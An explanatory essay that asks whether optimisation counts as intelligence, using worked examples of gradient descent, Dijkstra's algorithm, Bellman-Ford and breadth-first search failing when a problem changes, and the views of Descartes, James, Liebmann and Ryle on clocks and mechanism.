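# Does Optimisation Count as Intelligence? Gradient Descent and the Test of Changing the Problem

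## The question and the ideas it rests on

Optimisation is the search through a set of possibilities for the one that scores best on some measurable quantity. Route planners optimise when they pick the quickest road to an airport. Engineers optimise when they train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, by changing those values to make the error in its answers as small as possible. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and biology disagree about whether a system that optimises well is intelligent. Much of the disagreement is about what the system does when its problem changes.

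An early example is a program that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1956 to demonstrate a new computer, the ARMAC, to people who knew nothing about computing. The program found the shortest route between any two of 64 Dutch cities. In *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra* (Frana and Misa, 2010), he says he designed it in about twenty minutes on a café terrace in Amsterdam, without pencil or paper. By 2001, when he gave the interview, travel planners widely used the same procedure.

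The program first assigns a distance of zero to the starting city and infinity to every other city. It then takes the city with the smallest distance that is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through this city gives any neighbour a shorter distance than its current one. It repeats these steps until the destination's distance is final. A final distance never needs correcting, because no road has a negative length and so a detour through a more distant city can't make the route shorter.

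The program always finds the shortest route on its map, but one could still say that the intelligence was all Dijkstra's and that the program is merely effective. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes applying skills that a system already has from generating new ones, and calls only the second "intelligence". On this account, either can solve a task if all the conditions are known in advance, so a correct answer does not show which one produced it.

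### The two positions

On the first position, following a search rule is not intelligence, however good the results, unless the system can recognise when the rule no longer suits the problem and change the rule. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They hold that intelligence consists in a process, not in its products. In this process, a solver tries something, meets resistance, changes its framing of the problem when the resistance shows that the framing is inadequate, revises, and repeats. They find this cycle in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and in slime moulds, and partly in machine learning. But they say that none of the current AI systems that plan and use tools over many steps frames the problem it is solving.

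On the second position, efficient, adaptive search across many goals is a form of intelligence in its own right. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure biological intelligence by comparing the resources an organism's search uses with those a random search would use. The organism's search efficiency is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of random to actual use, so a value of 2 means the organism uses a hundredth of the resources. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats intelligence as flexible problem-solving, and counts a group of cells that organises itself into a body as an example, since the cells are searching a space of possible shapes. Neither account requires the system to recognise the limits of its own method.

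*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) partly accommodates both sides. It defines intelligence as optimising under a specified objective, and wisdom as the capacity that governs whether and how to pursue that objective at all. Its example is a patient who takes a painkiller for back pain. The painkiller serves the objective of reducing pain very well, but the patient keeps taking it, in rising doses, until the underlying damage is beyond repair. Under these definitions, Dijkstra's program is intelligent without qualification, and what the first position asks for is called wisdom. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to use the word "intelligence", but agreeing on definitions would not settle which systems have wisdom or what it takes to build it.

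### Objective, search space, method and domain

Suppose a baker wants to improve a loaf. The *objective* is the quantity to minimise or maximise, here the number of faults that customers find in the bread. The *search space* is the set of candidate solutions, here every combination of flour, water, yeast and baking time. An optimisation problem consists of a search space A and an objective f that assigns a number to each member of A. Solving it means finding a member x* such that f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every x in A. Putting a minus sign in front of f turns a maximisation problem into a minimisation problem.

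The *method* is the fixed rule that picks the next candidate to try. The baker's might be to alter one quantity slightly and keep the alteration if the loaf improves. Gradient descent is a method for objectives that have a slope at each point, and its rule fits on one line:

x(next) = x − η∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which points in the direction in which f rises most steeply, and η is a number that sets the length of the step. The minus sign makes the step go downhill. *Gradient Descent*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the adjustable values of a neural network to a position on a landscape and the network's error to the altitude. In this comparison, the method can use only the current position and the slope there.

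A *local minimum* is a point better than all its neighbours. The baker has reached one when every small change to the recipe makes the loaf worse, even though a very different recipe, with half the yeast and an overnight rise, would make a better loaf. The best recipe of all is the *global minimum*. If the landscape is a single bowl, the local minimum is also the global minimum, and a method that only goes downhill can reach it.

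A *problem domain* is a class of problems that share a kind of search space, a kind of objective and a set of possible moves. For the baker, bread, cakes and biscuits belong to one domain because they all involve adjusting quantities and times and then tasting the result, while fixing a jammed oven door belongs to another. The idea is close to the "problem space" of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, which *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) summarises as a starting state, a set of operators (the permitted moves) and a goal state. Domains matter because a method's advantage depends on them. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* reports that the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready imply that an algorithm can beat others on some subset of optimisation problems only if it incorporates the characteristics of that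 subset. Dijkstra's procedure, for example, relies on no road having a negative length.

### A good point and a short path

Gradient descent leads to a good point, often a local minimum, but it does not reliably find the best solution, and it guarantees nothing about the length of the path there. It is commonly misdescribed as finding the shortest path to the best solution. Dijkstra's algorithm does guarantee a shortest path, because the candidate solutions it compares are themselves paths. In gradient descent each candidate is a point, and the path is just the series of candidates the method has tried.

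The path gradient descent takes is usually not straight, because the steepest way down seldom points at the bottom. For example, the function f(x, y) = (x² + 10y²)/2 forms a long, narrow valley whose lowest point is at (0, 0). At (10, 1), the gradient is (10, 10), so a first step from there goes at 45 degrees to the valley's long axis. The lowest point lies in a direction less than 6 degrees from that axis.

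In *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019) study how much longer the path can become. They compare the total length of all the steps with the straight-line distance from the start to the nearest best point. The answer depends on the condition number κ, which for a bowl with a quadratic formula is the ratio of its sharpest curvature to its gentlest (10 in the valley above). For such bowls, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance grows at most like √(log κ), or like the square root of the number of dimensions if that is smaller, and they construct cases in which it grows at that rate. For a wider class of landscapes, their upper bound grows like √κ. For landscapes known only to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped in a loose sense, they prove a bound that is exponential in the number of dimensions. These are worst cases, and the modest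 growth for quadratic bowls shows that the path can be fairly direct.

Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees that the route it returns is the shortest, but not that it finds the route efficiently. To find the shortest route from Rotterdam to Groningen, it first works out the shortest route to every city on the map that is nearer to Rotterdam than Groningen is, including those due south of Rotterdam.

### Four degrees of change

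A change to the problem can be as small as a new address or as large as a new line of business. The four degrees below are a working classification for comparing such cases and do not come from the literature. The examples all start with a driver whose route planner runs Dijkstra's algorithm.

1. The target or the start moves. The driver decides on Maastricht instead of Groningen. The map and the rule stay as they were, and the program runs again with a new destination.
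2. An obstacle appears. The police close a bridge. The old route is now useless, but once someone deletes the bridge from the map the same rule finds the best of the remaining routes.
3. The landscape breaks an assumption of the method. The driver buys an electric car and wants the route that uses the least energy. The rule still runs, but its answers may be wrong.
4. The problem is of another kind, for which the method's moves are not defined. The driver wonders how to word an apology to the host for arriving late. There are no cities and no roads in this problem, and the rule has no next step to take.

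The third degree needs more explanation because here the method can fail while appearing to work. An electric car recovers energy when it brakes downhill, so its net energy use on a road may be positive, zero or negative (Dorfman, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023, *Optimal energetic paths for electric cars*). Suppose that the direct road from A to B uses 2 units of energy, while a road over a hill uses 3 units up to the summit C and recovers 2 on the way down to B. The hill road is better, since it uses only 1 unit overall. Dijkstra's procedure compares B at 2 with C at 3, marks B as final and stops, so it returns the worse route with no error message.

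Ahmadi and Jalili (2025), in *A Fast Heuristic Search Approach for Energy-Optimal Profile Routing for Electric Vehicles*, describe several ways that researchers have dealt with this difficulty. An older algorithm, Bellman-Ford, handles negative costs but tends to be slower. Other researchers let Dijkstra's procedure reopen places it had already settled, which can make the search take far longer. A neater solution shifts all the costs so that none is negative, in effect by counting the energy stored in the car's height along with the energy in its battery, so that rolling downhill no longer looks like a gain. A full battery cannot take in more energy, however, so the cost of a descent also depends on the charge at the top. Ahmadi and Jalili therefore search over all possible starting charges at once, and on real road networks their program performs about as well as one that is given the starting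 charge. Dorfman and colleagues call their own adaptations of the classical algorithms "simple, but subtle". In every case the researchers, rather than the algorithms, recognised the broken assumption and changed the method.

The degree of a change on this scale therefore depends on the method. Negative edge weights, for example, violate an assumption of Dijkstra's algorithm but not of Bellman-Ford. Whether a change reaches the fourth degree also depends on how someone describes the problem. A sliding-tile puzzle has no cities, but a programmer can treat each arrangement of the tiles as a city and each legal move as a road of length one. Dijkstra's algorithm then solves the puzzle without alteration. The new description turns a problem of another kind into a change of map, and most people would say the programmer did the clever part.

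### Three questions

People who argue about optimisers often treat three questions as one: whether a system reaches its goal, whether it can reach the goal another way, and whether it can detect that its method has stopped working.

Many definitions of intelligence are only about reaching goals. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) collects five definitions, including one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent could score well on this measure with one very robust method, or with many methods and a good sense of when to drop each.

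*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) credits the psychologist William James with a definition of intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". The paper itself assesses a system by how well it can reach a target from diverse starting positions. "Variable means" is ambiguous, though. When the bridge closes, the route planner uses the same rule to find a different road, which counts as a different means only if "means" refers to the road rather than the rule. Much of the disagreement between the two positions comes from this ambiguity, because the first requires a new rule while the second can accept a new road.

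Detecting that a method has stopped working is another separate ability, and a system can have it without the others. A pocket calculator that shows an error when someone divides by zero has detected that its procedure does not apply, but it has no other procedure to try. In the electric-car case, the route planner has no check that would detect that its method has stopped working. It can report that no route exists when no road leads to the destination, because the distance there stays at infinity. This resembles detecting a failure, but the method has worked and has produced a correct finding about the map.

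In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) makes this point against machine learning in general and calls for methods that can answer "I do not know". He defines an optimisation method as a process that produces a mapping from every possible input to some output, so there is always an answer. This definition does not rule out "I do not know", since a designer can include it among the outputs. But the designer must then also supply a test for when to give that output, because a rule for choosing the next candidate does not contain one. Ibias works for a company, Avatar Cognition, and his paper recommends alternatives to optimisation, so it is partly advocacy.

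Moving a target or closing a bridge can show whether a system reaches its goal by a new route. These changes reveal little about whether it can recognise a failed method, because the method has not failed in either case. Only a change of the third or fourth degree tests that ability.

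## What gradient descent does when the problem changes

Gradient descent is simple enough to run by hand, so anyone can follow what it does after each kind of change. When there is only one number to adjust, the formula becomes

new x = old x − step size × slope

where the slope is that of the objective at the old x. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy first suggested the method in 1847.

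The objective (x − 3)², for example, is smallest at x = 3 and has the slope 2(x − 3). At x = 0 the slope is −6, so with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves x to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves x to 1.08, and the one after that moves it to 1.464. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after 20 steps x is about 2.97.

### Moving the target

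Suppose x has reached 3 and someone changes the objective to (x + 2)², which is smallest at −2. The slope at 3 is now 10, so the next values are 2, 1.2 and 0.56, approaching −2. The rule computes the slope afresh at every step and keeps nothing from the old objective, so it works as well on the new objective as on the old one, without repair or a restart.

This works only if the steps are still long enough. Engineers often shrink the step size during a run so that x settles more precisely. If they halve it every 20 steps, the step size is about 0.0001 after 200 steps. If the target then moves from 3 to −2, the remaining steps together move x less than 0.04 towards it, although the new target is 5 away. A schedule that helps with a fixed target can make the method fail at the mildest degree of change.

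### A steeper bowl

If the objective changes to 15x² and the step size stays at 0.1, the slope is 30x and each step replaces x with x − 3x = −2x. Starting from x = 1, the values are −2, 4, −8 and 16, and after 20 steps x is over a million. Every step moves towards the lowest point, at 0, but overshoots it by more than the last. The objective rises from 15 to 60 to 240 in the first two steps. The formula uses only the slope, not the objective's value, so it cannot detect this rise.

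Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, set out the general condition. For a parabola, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by

1 − step size × curvature

where the curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the run diverges when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size. At a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20. The curvature of (x − 3)² is 2, well inside the limit, while that of 15x² is 30. With a step size of 0.05 the factor for 15x² would be −0.5, and x would jump from side to side but halve its distance each time. The steeper bowl therefore breaks an assumption that came in with the choice of 0.1, and a more cautious engineer would never have met the problem.

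When the landscape is not a parabola, crossing the limit need not cause divergence. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) shows that, under mild conditions, a step size slightly above the limit allows x to alternate between two points on either side of a minimum. The objective (x² − 1)² has a minimum at x = 1 with a curvature of 8, so the limit on the step size is 0.25. At 0.26, a run that starts close to 1 settles into alternating between about 0.89 and 1.08. In the neural networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, the curvature typically hovered at or just above the limit while the error kept falling over the longer run. An engineer who added an alarm for excessive curvature would therefore get many false alarms, so this assumption is harder to monitor than the parabola example suggests.

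### Two valleys and a staircase

The objective (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has two valleys. Starting from x = 2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves first to 1.757 and then steadily down to about 0.96, where the slope is zero. The objective there is about 0.29. In the other valley, near x = −1.04, it is about −0.31, which is better. To get there, x would have to cross a ridge near 0.08, where the objective is about 1.01, and steps this short only go downhill.

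A start at x = 0 would have led to the better valley. So would a step size of 0.1 from the original start, because the first step would be 2.43 long and land at −0.43, beyond the ridge. Either result would be luck, since the formula contains no information about the other valley. With the same step size of 0.1, gradient descent diverged on 15x².

*Maths in a minute* (2021), an article in the popular mathematics magazine *Plus*, argues that local minima matter less when there are many numbers to adjust. A local minimum stops gradient descent only if it is the lowest point in every direction, and with thousands of directions at least one will usually still lead down. A point that is low in some directions and high in others is called a saddle point. The article concludes that gradient descent has "a really good chance" of reaching the global minimum.

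The argument does not fully support that conclusion. Take 20 separate numbers, give each its own copy of the two-valley objective, and add up the results. The combined landscape has about 3.5 billion points where the slope is zero, and nearly all of them are saddle points, as the article would predict. But about a million are local minima, and only one of these is the best. If each number starts at random between −2 and 2, gradient descent with short steps reaches the best minimum about once in 500,000 runs. Because gradient descent seldom settles at a saddle point, we can infer little about where it ends up from how common saddle points are. The practical question is how much worse the other minima are, and we can't answer it by counting them.

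Gradient descent does not move when the objective is shaped like a staircase. Let the objective be x rounded down to a whole number, for x between 0 and 10. At x = 3.5 the objective is 3 and the slope is zero, so the new x is 3.5 − 0.1 × 0 = 3.5, even though any x below 3 would be better. The baker who counts the faults in a loaf has an objective of this kind, because one more gram of water rarely changes the count. Plus describes gradient descent as a technique for smooth functions, and a staircase is not smooth. The slope is also zero at the bottom of a bowl, so a computer programmed to stop and report a solution when the slope reaches zero will report one on the staircase as well as in the bowl.

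The baker can fix this by grading how bad each fault is on a continuous scale, which gives the objective a slope again. Or a programmer can replace gradient descent with a rule that compares the objective at x − 1 and x + 1 and moves to the point where it is lower. Starting at 3.5, this rule moves to 2.5, 1.5 and then 0.5. In both cases, a person has to notice that the slope has become useless.

### What the common refinements repair

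Few people use gradient descent in exactly this plain form. Four common refinements repair some of these failures.

*Momentum* adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one, often 0.9, so that x moves somewhat like a heavy ball. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a parabola this raises the limit on curvature from 2/(step size) to (2 + 2β)/(step size). With β = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the limit is 38. The run on 15x² now converges, but one on 20x², with a curvature of 40, still diverges. A variant by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov lowers the limit to about 13.6 at the same settings, so it fails on 15x² and on some parabolas with lower curvature that the plain method can handle.

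Momentum can also carry x over a ridge, whether or not the next valley is better. On the two-valley objective, with a step size of 0.01 and β = 0.9, x starts at 2, passes through the valley at 0.96, crosses the ridge on the seventh step and settles in the better valley, near −1.04. When x starts at −2, it passes through the better valley, crosses the ridge in the other direction and settles near 0.96. Plain gradient descent would have found the better valley from there.

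*Adaptive step sizes* adjust the step to the steepness of the landscape. In the simplest version, the program divides the slope by its own size, so every step is 0.1 long. On 15x², x goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8 and ends up within 0.1 of the lowest point. Adam, a well-known method of this kind, uses running averages of recent slopes instead, and adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. On the staircase, the slope is zero, and dividing it by that constant still gives zero.

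Unlike the plain formula, *line search* tests a step before taking it. If the step doesn't lower the objective by enough, the program shortens it. On 15x² from x = 1, the first proposed step leads to −2 and raises the objective from 15 to 60, so the program halves the step. The shorter step leads to −0.5 and lowers the objective to 3.75, so the program accepts it. At the bottom of the worse valley, there is no step to test because the slope is zero.

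*Random restarts* run gradient descent from several starting points and keep the best result. On the two-valley objective, a start chosen uniformly at random between −2 and 2 has about a 52 per cent chance of leading to the better valley, so five starts have about a 97 per cent chance of finding it at least once. With 20 numbers to adjust, the chance for each start falls to the one in 500,000 given above. On the staircase, every run stays where it starts, so restarting amounts to guessing at random and keeping the best guess, which can still find a lower stair.

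These refinements let the method work on more landscapes, but they keep most of its assumptions. All four rely on slopes to guide each run and on an objective that somebody has already chosen. The restarts also depend on at least one starting point leading down to a good valley.

### Two route-finders at a wall

Route-finding has a problem much like the one at the ridge. In this example, a robot on a 5 by 5 grid can move one square at a time, up, down, left or right. In the drawing, the start S is at column 1, row 3, written (1,3). The goal G is at (5,3), and a wall fills (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4).

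```
row 1    .  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  .  #  .  .
row 3    S  .  #  .  G
row 4    .  .  #  .  .
row 5    .  .  .  .  .
```

Suppose the robot's rule is to move only to squares closer to the goal. It goes from (1,3) to (2,3) and stops, because the wall blocks the square ahead and every other move leads away from the goal. William James described iron filings that behave much the same way when a card separates them from a magnet.

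Breadth-first search, another fixed rule, finds a way round the wall. It lists every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and so on, recording how it reached each one. It reaches the goal in the eighth round, and its records give a route of eight moves, for example up to row 1, across, and down again. Without the wall, the route would take four moves. Because the goal is the farthest open square from the start, the search visits all 21 other open squares first, while the simpler rule stops after two.

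The program follows the same rule with or without the wall, as the route planner did when the bridge closed. It succeeds because it keeps a list of squares to explore, including those that lead away from the goal.

The mathematician Edward Moore published this method for finding the shortest path through a maze. According to *Shortest Paths*, a University of Illinois textbook chapter, he began working on the problem after a visitor asked why Theseus, Claude Shannon's maze-solving robot, did not always find the shortest path. Moore wrote that his methods "require no foresight or ingenuity, and hence deserve to be called algorithms". Those who think intelligence requires recognising the limits of one's method could quote him in support, at least about the running program.

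Breadth-first search has its own assumption, that every move takes the same time. If the wall square at (3,3) is replaced with a door that takes ten minutes to get through, and every other move takes one minute, breadth-first search returns the four-move route through the door. That route takes 13 minutes, although the way round takes eight. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the eight-minute route because it explores places in order of total travel time from the start rather than number of moves.

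### A negative road

Dijkstra's algorithm can fail when a road has a negative weight, as with the electric car on the hill. Consider three one-way roads: A to B has weight 2, A to C has weight 5, and C to B has weight −4. The lowest-weight route from A to B goes through C and totals 1, but the algorithm finalises B at 2 and returns that without warning.

Letting the procedure continue would not help. As described in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959), it examines only roads to places that are not yet final, so when C becomes final it ignores the road from C to B. The paper gives each connection a "length" and never states that a length cannot be negative, presumably because ordinary lengths never are.

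The assumption is easy to overlook, even in a proof that the algorithm is correct. In the lecture notes *Dijkstra's Algorithm*, Whitty gives such a proof, then points out that it must contain an error if negative costs are allowed, although it seems to make no assumption about them. The error is in a step that assumes a whole route costs at least as much as its first part, which is true only if the rest of the route doesn't reduce the total.

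Adding the same amount to every road until no cost is negative doesn't work, because a route with more roads gains more added cost, as course notes from the University of Washington explain. With 4 added to each road in the example, the direct road costs 6 and the route through C costs 9, so the algorithm still picks the direct road. The kind of shift that helps with the electric car also works here. It subtracts 4 from the cost of every road into C and adds 4 to the cost of every road out of it. A to C then costs 1 and C to B costs 0, while the total for any route through C stays the same. Dijkstra's algorithm now returns the correct answer, 1.

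Programmers can also add a warning. NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, includes a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that raises an error if it finds a shorter path to a place whose distance it has already made final. On the three roads above, a request for the distances from A to all places produces the message "Contradictory paths found", followed by "negative weights?". The check catches the mistake only if the search continues after making it, so a request for the distance to B alone returns 2 with no message. The program stops as soon as B is final and never examines the road from C.

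The version of Dijkstra's algorithm that reopens settled places gives the correct answer on the three roads. According to the University of Illinois chapter, it is usually fast, but on some maps adding two places doubles the work. Bellman-Ford instead goes through every road on the map and lowers any distance that the road can improve. It makes one fewer pass than there are places. With three places, it makes two passes and finds that B is at distance 1.

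Bellman-Ford assumes that no loop of roads has a negative total cost. If a driver could reach such a loop, each trip round it would lower the cost further, so no cheapest route would exist. The algorithm tests for this by checking every road once more. If any distance can still fall, it returns "Negative cycle!" instead of an answer. A fixed rule can therefore include a test of its own assumption, if a designer knows what to test for. But Bellman-Ford has no other method to use when the test fails, and adding one would require another rule for switching to it.

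This extra robustness used to take a lot of computing time. On a map where almost every pair of places has a direct road, Bellman-Ford's running time grows with the cube of the number of places. Khanna and Song (2026), in *An n2+o(1) Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths*, give a randomised method whose running time, with high probability, grows only slightly faster than the square. This is close to the best possible, since reading such a map already takes time that grows with the square. The task is still to find the distances or report a negative loop.

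Optimisers differ greatly in which changes to a problem they can handle. Gradient descent can still reach a target that has moved, but it can diverge if the bowl becomes steeper. Breadth-first search can find a way around a new wall, but it doesn't account for a door that is slow to pass through. In their plain forms, neither method checks whether its assumptions hold, and neither does Dijkstra's original procedure.

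## The argument that intelligence must know when to change its method

An optimiser that returns a wrong answer without a warning is a recent target of an old complaint about machines. René Descartes, Otto Liebmann and Gilbert Ryle all made this complaint about clocks, but each found something different lacking.

### Three clocks

In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling real people from imagined machines that looked and behaved like them. First, a machine might speak, and even cry out when touched, but it could not arrange its words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, while a machine needs a particular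 arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning too unlikely to take seriously, that a machine could have enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in a life.

Some animals are better than people at particular tasks. Descartes took this as evidence that they have no reason at all, because a creature with more reason than people would do everything better. He compared these animals to a clock, which is made of wheels and weights but measures time more exactly than people can.

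The language test is now much less convincing. Even Ibias, who thinks AI research has taken the wrong direction, accepts that in 2023 a program arguably passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The argument about arrangements is also weakened because Descartes assumed that each action needs its own arrangement, but a single neural network can translate a letter and correct a sum. He also did not consider machines that rearrange their own parts, which is roughly what a computer does when it trains a network by gradient descent. His point about uneven performance is more convincing, because a system's brilliance at one task is poor evidence of general ability if it is helpless at the next.

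William James was more interested in what a system does when something is in its way than in how many things it can do. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he contrasts iron filings, which press for ever against a card covering a magnet and never move round the card's edge, with Romeo, who climbs a wall between him and Juliet or finds another way round. Air bubbles in a pail of water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog explores until it finds the rim. Romeo and the frog vary their path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path and reach the end only if nothing blocks it. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them is the mark of a mind.

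James's evidence includes a headless frog. If an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes reasoned that a mere mechanism would go on moving the stump, just as the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other. They inferred that the frog's spinal cord acts for a purpose. James reported their reasoning without endorsing it, and in his next chapter he compared the frog's movements to those of a jumping-jack, a toy whose limbs jerk when someone pulls a string. If a spinal cord can find another means to the same end, what Romeo does is less demanding than it looks.

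James also reports an argument by the German philosopher Liebmann about noticing one's own mistakes. A clock that runs slow cannot notice this and try to speed up. It follows the laws of mechanics exactly as a good clock does, and nothing in it marks the result as wrong. A man's brain also follows these laws when it misfires and makes him say "Twice four are two", but he realises at once that he has made a mistake.

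Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, added an account of what noticing a mistake involves. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he observed that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, but people call only those responsible for the clock and the seal intelligent. Intelligent performers apply a standard rather than merely meeting one, as the clock and the seal do. They are "ready to detect and correct lapses", build on successes and learn from other people's examples. Ryle's mountaineer, crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, tests each foothold, avoids repeating a mistake and keeps using any new trick that works.

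Some modern clocks do correct their lapses. A radio-controlled clock compares its time with a broadcast signal and resets itself when the two differ. It follows a rule that its designers chose, and if the transmitter sent out the wrong time, the clock would reset itself to that time. Anyone who accepts Ryle's account but does not want to call this clock intelligent must therefore also require it to detect when its method of correcting errors has stopped working.

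### A different path or a different method

James's examples require a different path to the same end. A robot that uses breadth-first search meets this requirement when it goes around a wall, although its rule stays the same. This does not show whether the robot pursues its goal in James's full sense, for the sake of the result. James admitted that useful behaviour alone cannot settle that question, because digestion and plant growth are also useful, and most people attribute them to automatic mechanism.

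To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill or by luck, Ryle would watch what happens when the wind strengthens, the range alters and the target moves. A skilled soldier's second shot may be poor, but his next few will probably land closer to the centre. Gradient descent does much the same after someone moves the lowest point of a bowl. But Ryle would also consider the soldier's past record, his explanations for his misses and the advice he gives his neighbour about the wind.

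According to the strict argument, a system is intelligent only if it can recognise that its method no longer suits the problem and change the method. Finding a different path is not enough. The driver of the electric car, for example, needs a procedure that compares roads correctly, so trying more roads with Dijkstra's procedure would not help. Chis-Ciure and Levin, who measure intelligence by the efficiency of a search, can credit a system for finding a new path. Richardson and colleagues, who want a solver to revise its framing of the problem, are closer to Liebmann and Ryle. Both sides can appeal to James, because he never had to say whether Romeo found a new route by an old method or a new one.

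It is not always possible to say whether someone has changed method or only tried the next option, because the answer can depend on how we define the search space. Suppose that Romeo tries the gate, the wall and a drainpipe, then gives up and sends Juliet a letter asking her to come out. The letter is a new method if his search space is the set of ways into the garden, but it is just the next candidate if the space includes everything he could do to meet Juliet. In that case, a single rule such as "try whatever looks most promising" could have produced the whole sequence.

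The strict argument therefore requires a description of the search space and the rule that does not depend on how the story turned out. One can get this description for Dijkstra's program by reading the code, but nobody has one for a person. The code of a large neural network specifies how to calculate an answer from the weights (the network's adjustable values), but it does not show what strategy, if any, those weights carry out. The requirement to change method is clearest for the simplest systems, which also most obviously fail it.

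### The argument step by step

The argument against calling an optimiser intelligent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone outside the optimiser chooses its objective and its method.
2. Whoever makes that choice recognises that the objective and the method suit the problem.
3. Intelligence includes this kind of recognition.
4. Therefore, optimisation alone is not intelligence.

The conclusion does not follow from the argument as stated. A child who learns long division from a teacher has not chosen the method, but may still notice that it is a clumsy way to divide by ten. The argument needs a further premise, that a running optimiser does not itself recognise when its method is unsuitable. This is true of plain gradient descent and Dijkstra's original procedure, but not quite true of Bellman-Ford, which tests its own assumption about loops. The conclusion is also limited to optimisation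 alone, so the argument does not rule out that a program combining an optimiser with a second procedure for judging it might be intelligent. Critics reply that the second procedure is only another fixed rule.

*Someone outside the optimiser chooses its objective and its method.* This premise is true of every example so far, and of refinements such as line search, because a programmer supplies their rules too. A trained neural network is a harder case. Engineers choose the objective, the data and the update rule (the formula that adjusts the network), but they do not choose the steps by which the trained network adds two numbers, and often they do not know what those steps are. The premise is therefore true of the update rule, but applying it to the trained network requires a separate argument.

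If an outside origin were enough to disqualify a system, it would also disqualify people, who did not choose to feel hunger or curiosity. Ryle rejected judging operations by their origin: "What distinguishes sensible from silly operations is not their parentage but their procedure." This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the credit for a clock belongs to the people responsible for it, unless he meant that the clock gets no credit because it doesn't apply standards. On that reading, a clock that did apply standards would deserve the credit itself, whoever had built it.

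*Whoever makes that choice recognises that the objective and the method suit the problem.* The researchers who adapted shortest-path algorithms for electric cars did recognise this, but in other cases nobody does. An engineer may leave a step size at 0.1 because the last project used it, or may run a program that tries a hundred step sizes and keeps the best. A reader of Dijkstra's paper could have used his method correctly for years without knowing that it requires non-negative lengths. The premise describes careful design, but a method can also come to suit a problem through habit, copying or trial and error, so success alone does not show that anyone designed it carefully.

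### Is recognition part of intelligence?

Most disagreement is about the third premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, in effect rejects it by defining intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Other objections are based on how people use the word "intelligent" to describe each other.

Narrow experts seem intelligent. A heart surgeon may be unable to read a map or cook an egg, and few of her patients would think her less intelligent for it. This is a problem for Descartes' view, because he treated failure at other tasks as a sign of mere mechanism. It is not a problem for Ryle, who thought that boxers, surgeons, poets and salesmen each apply special standards to their own tasks, and who did not require them to be good at each other's.

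The strict argument can allow for the surgeon too, but only if its supporters state it carefully. Suppose she opens a patient's chest, finds an abnormality she has never seen and calls in a colleague. She has recognised that her method doesn't suit the problem, but she has no other method of her own to switch to. Most people would call this intelligent. So recognising a mismatch matters more than having many alternatives, and a system that can only stop and ask for help might have an important part of what the argument requires. A route planner that reported a negative road and refused to continue would have a small amount of it.

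People also rarely examine their own methods. They walk, make tea and add up bills without asking whether they are doing it the right way, so hardly anyone would count as intelligent if intelligence required constant review.

Ryle answers that intelligence is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. Glass can be brittle without ever breaking, because "brittle" means that it would break if something struck it. A careful driver has not imagined a runaway donkey but is ready to deal with one, and does not need to review the rules in a separate inner act. A witty person can distinguish good jokes from bad ones without being able to say what makes a joke good, and people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of logic. Ryle thought that a chess player could forget how to state the rules and still know how to play, as long as the player made legal moves and protested at illegal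 ones.

This answers the objection well, but it has consequences for machines. If recognition need not be a separate conscious act, the absence of such an act in a computer does not show that it lacks recognition. And if the ability shows only when conditions change, we cannot tell whether a person or a machine has it by watching them work under normal conditions. The claim that people would notice that a method had failed is then a prediction about what they would do, and it could be wrong.

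The last objection is that success might matter more than how a system reaches it. A patient wants the right diagnosis and has little reason to care whether the doctor reflected on the method. Ryle accepted that a single success proves little. In one of his examples, a drunk man at a chessboard makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, and the spectators attribute it to luck because most of his other moves break the rules or have no connection with the position. More successes, in positions that call for different moves, would persuade them otherwise. Ryle's view here is close to that of people who measure intelligence by results over a wide range of conditions.

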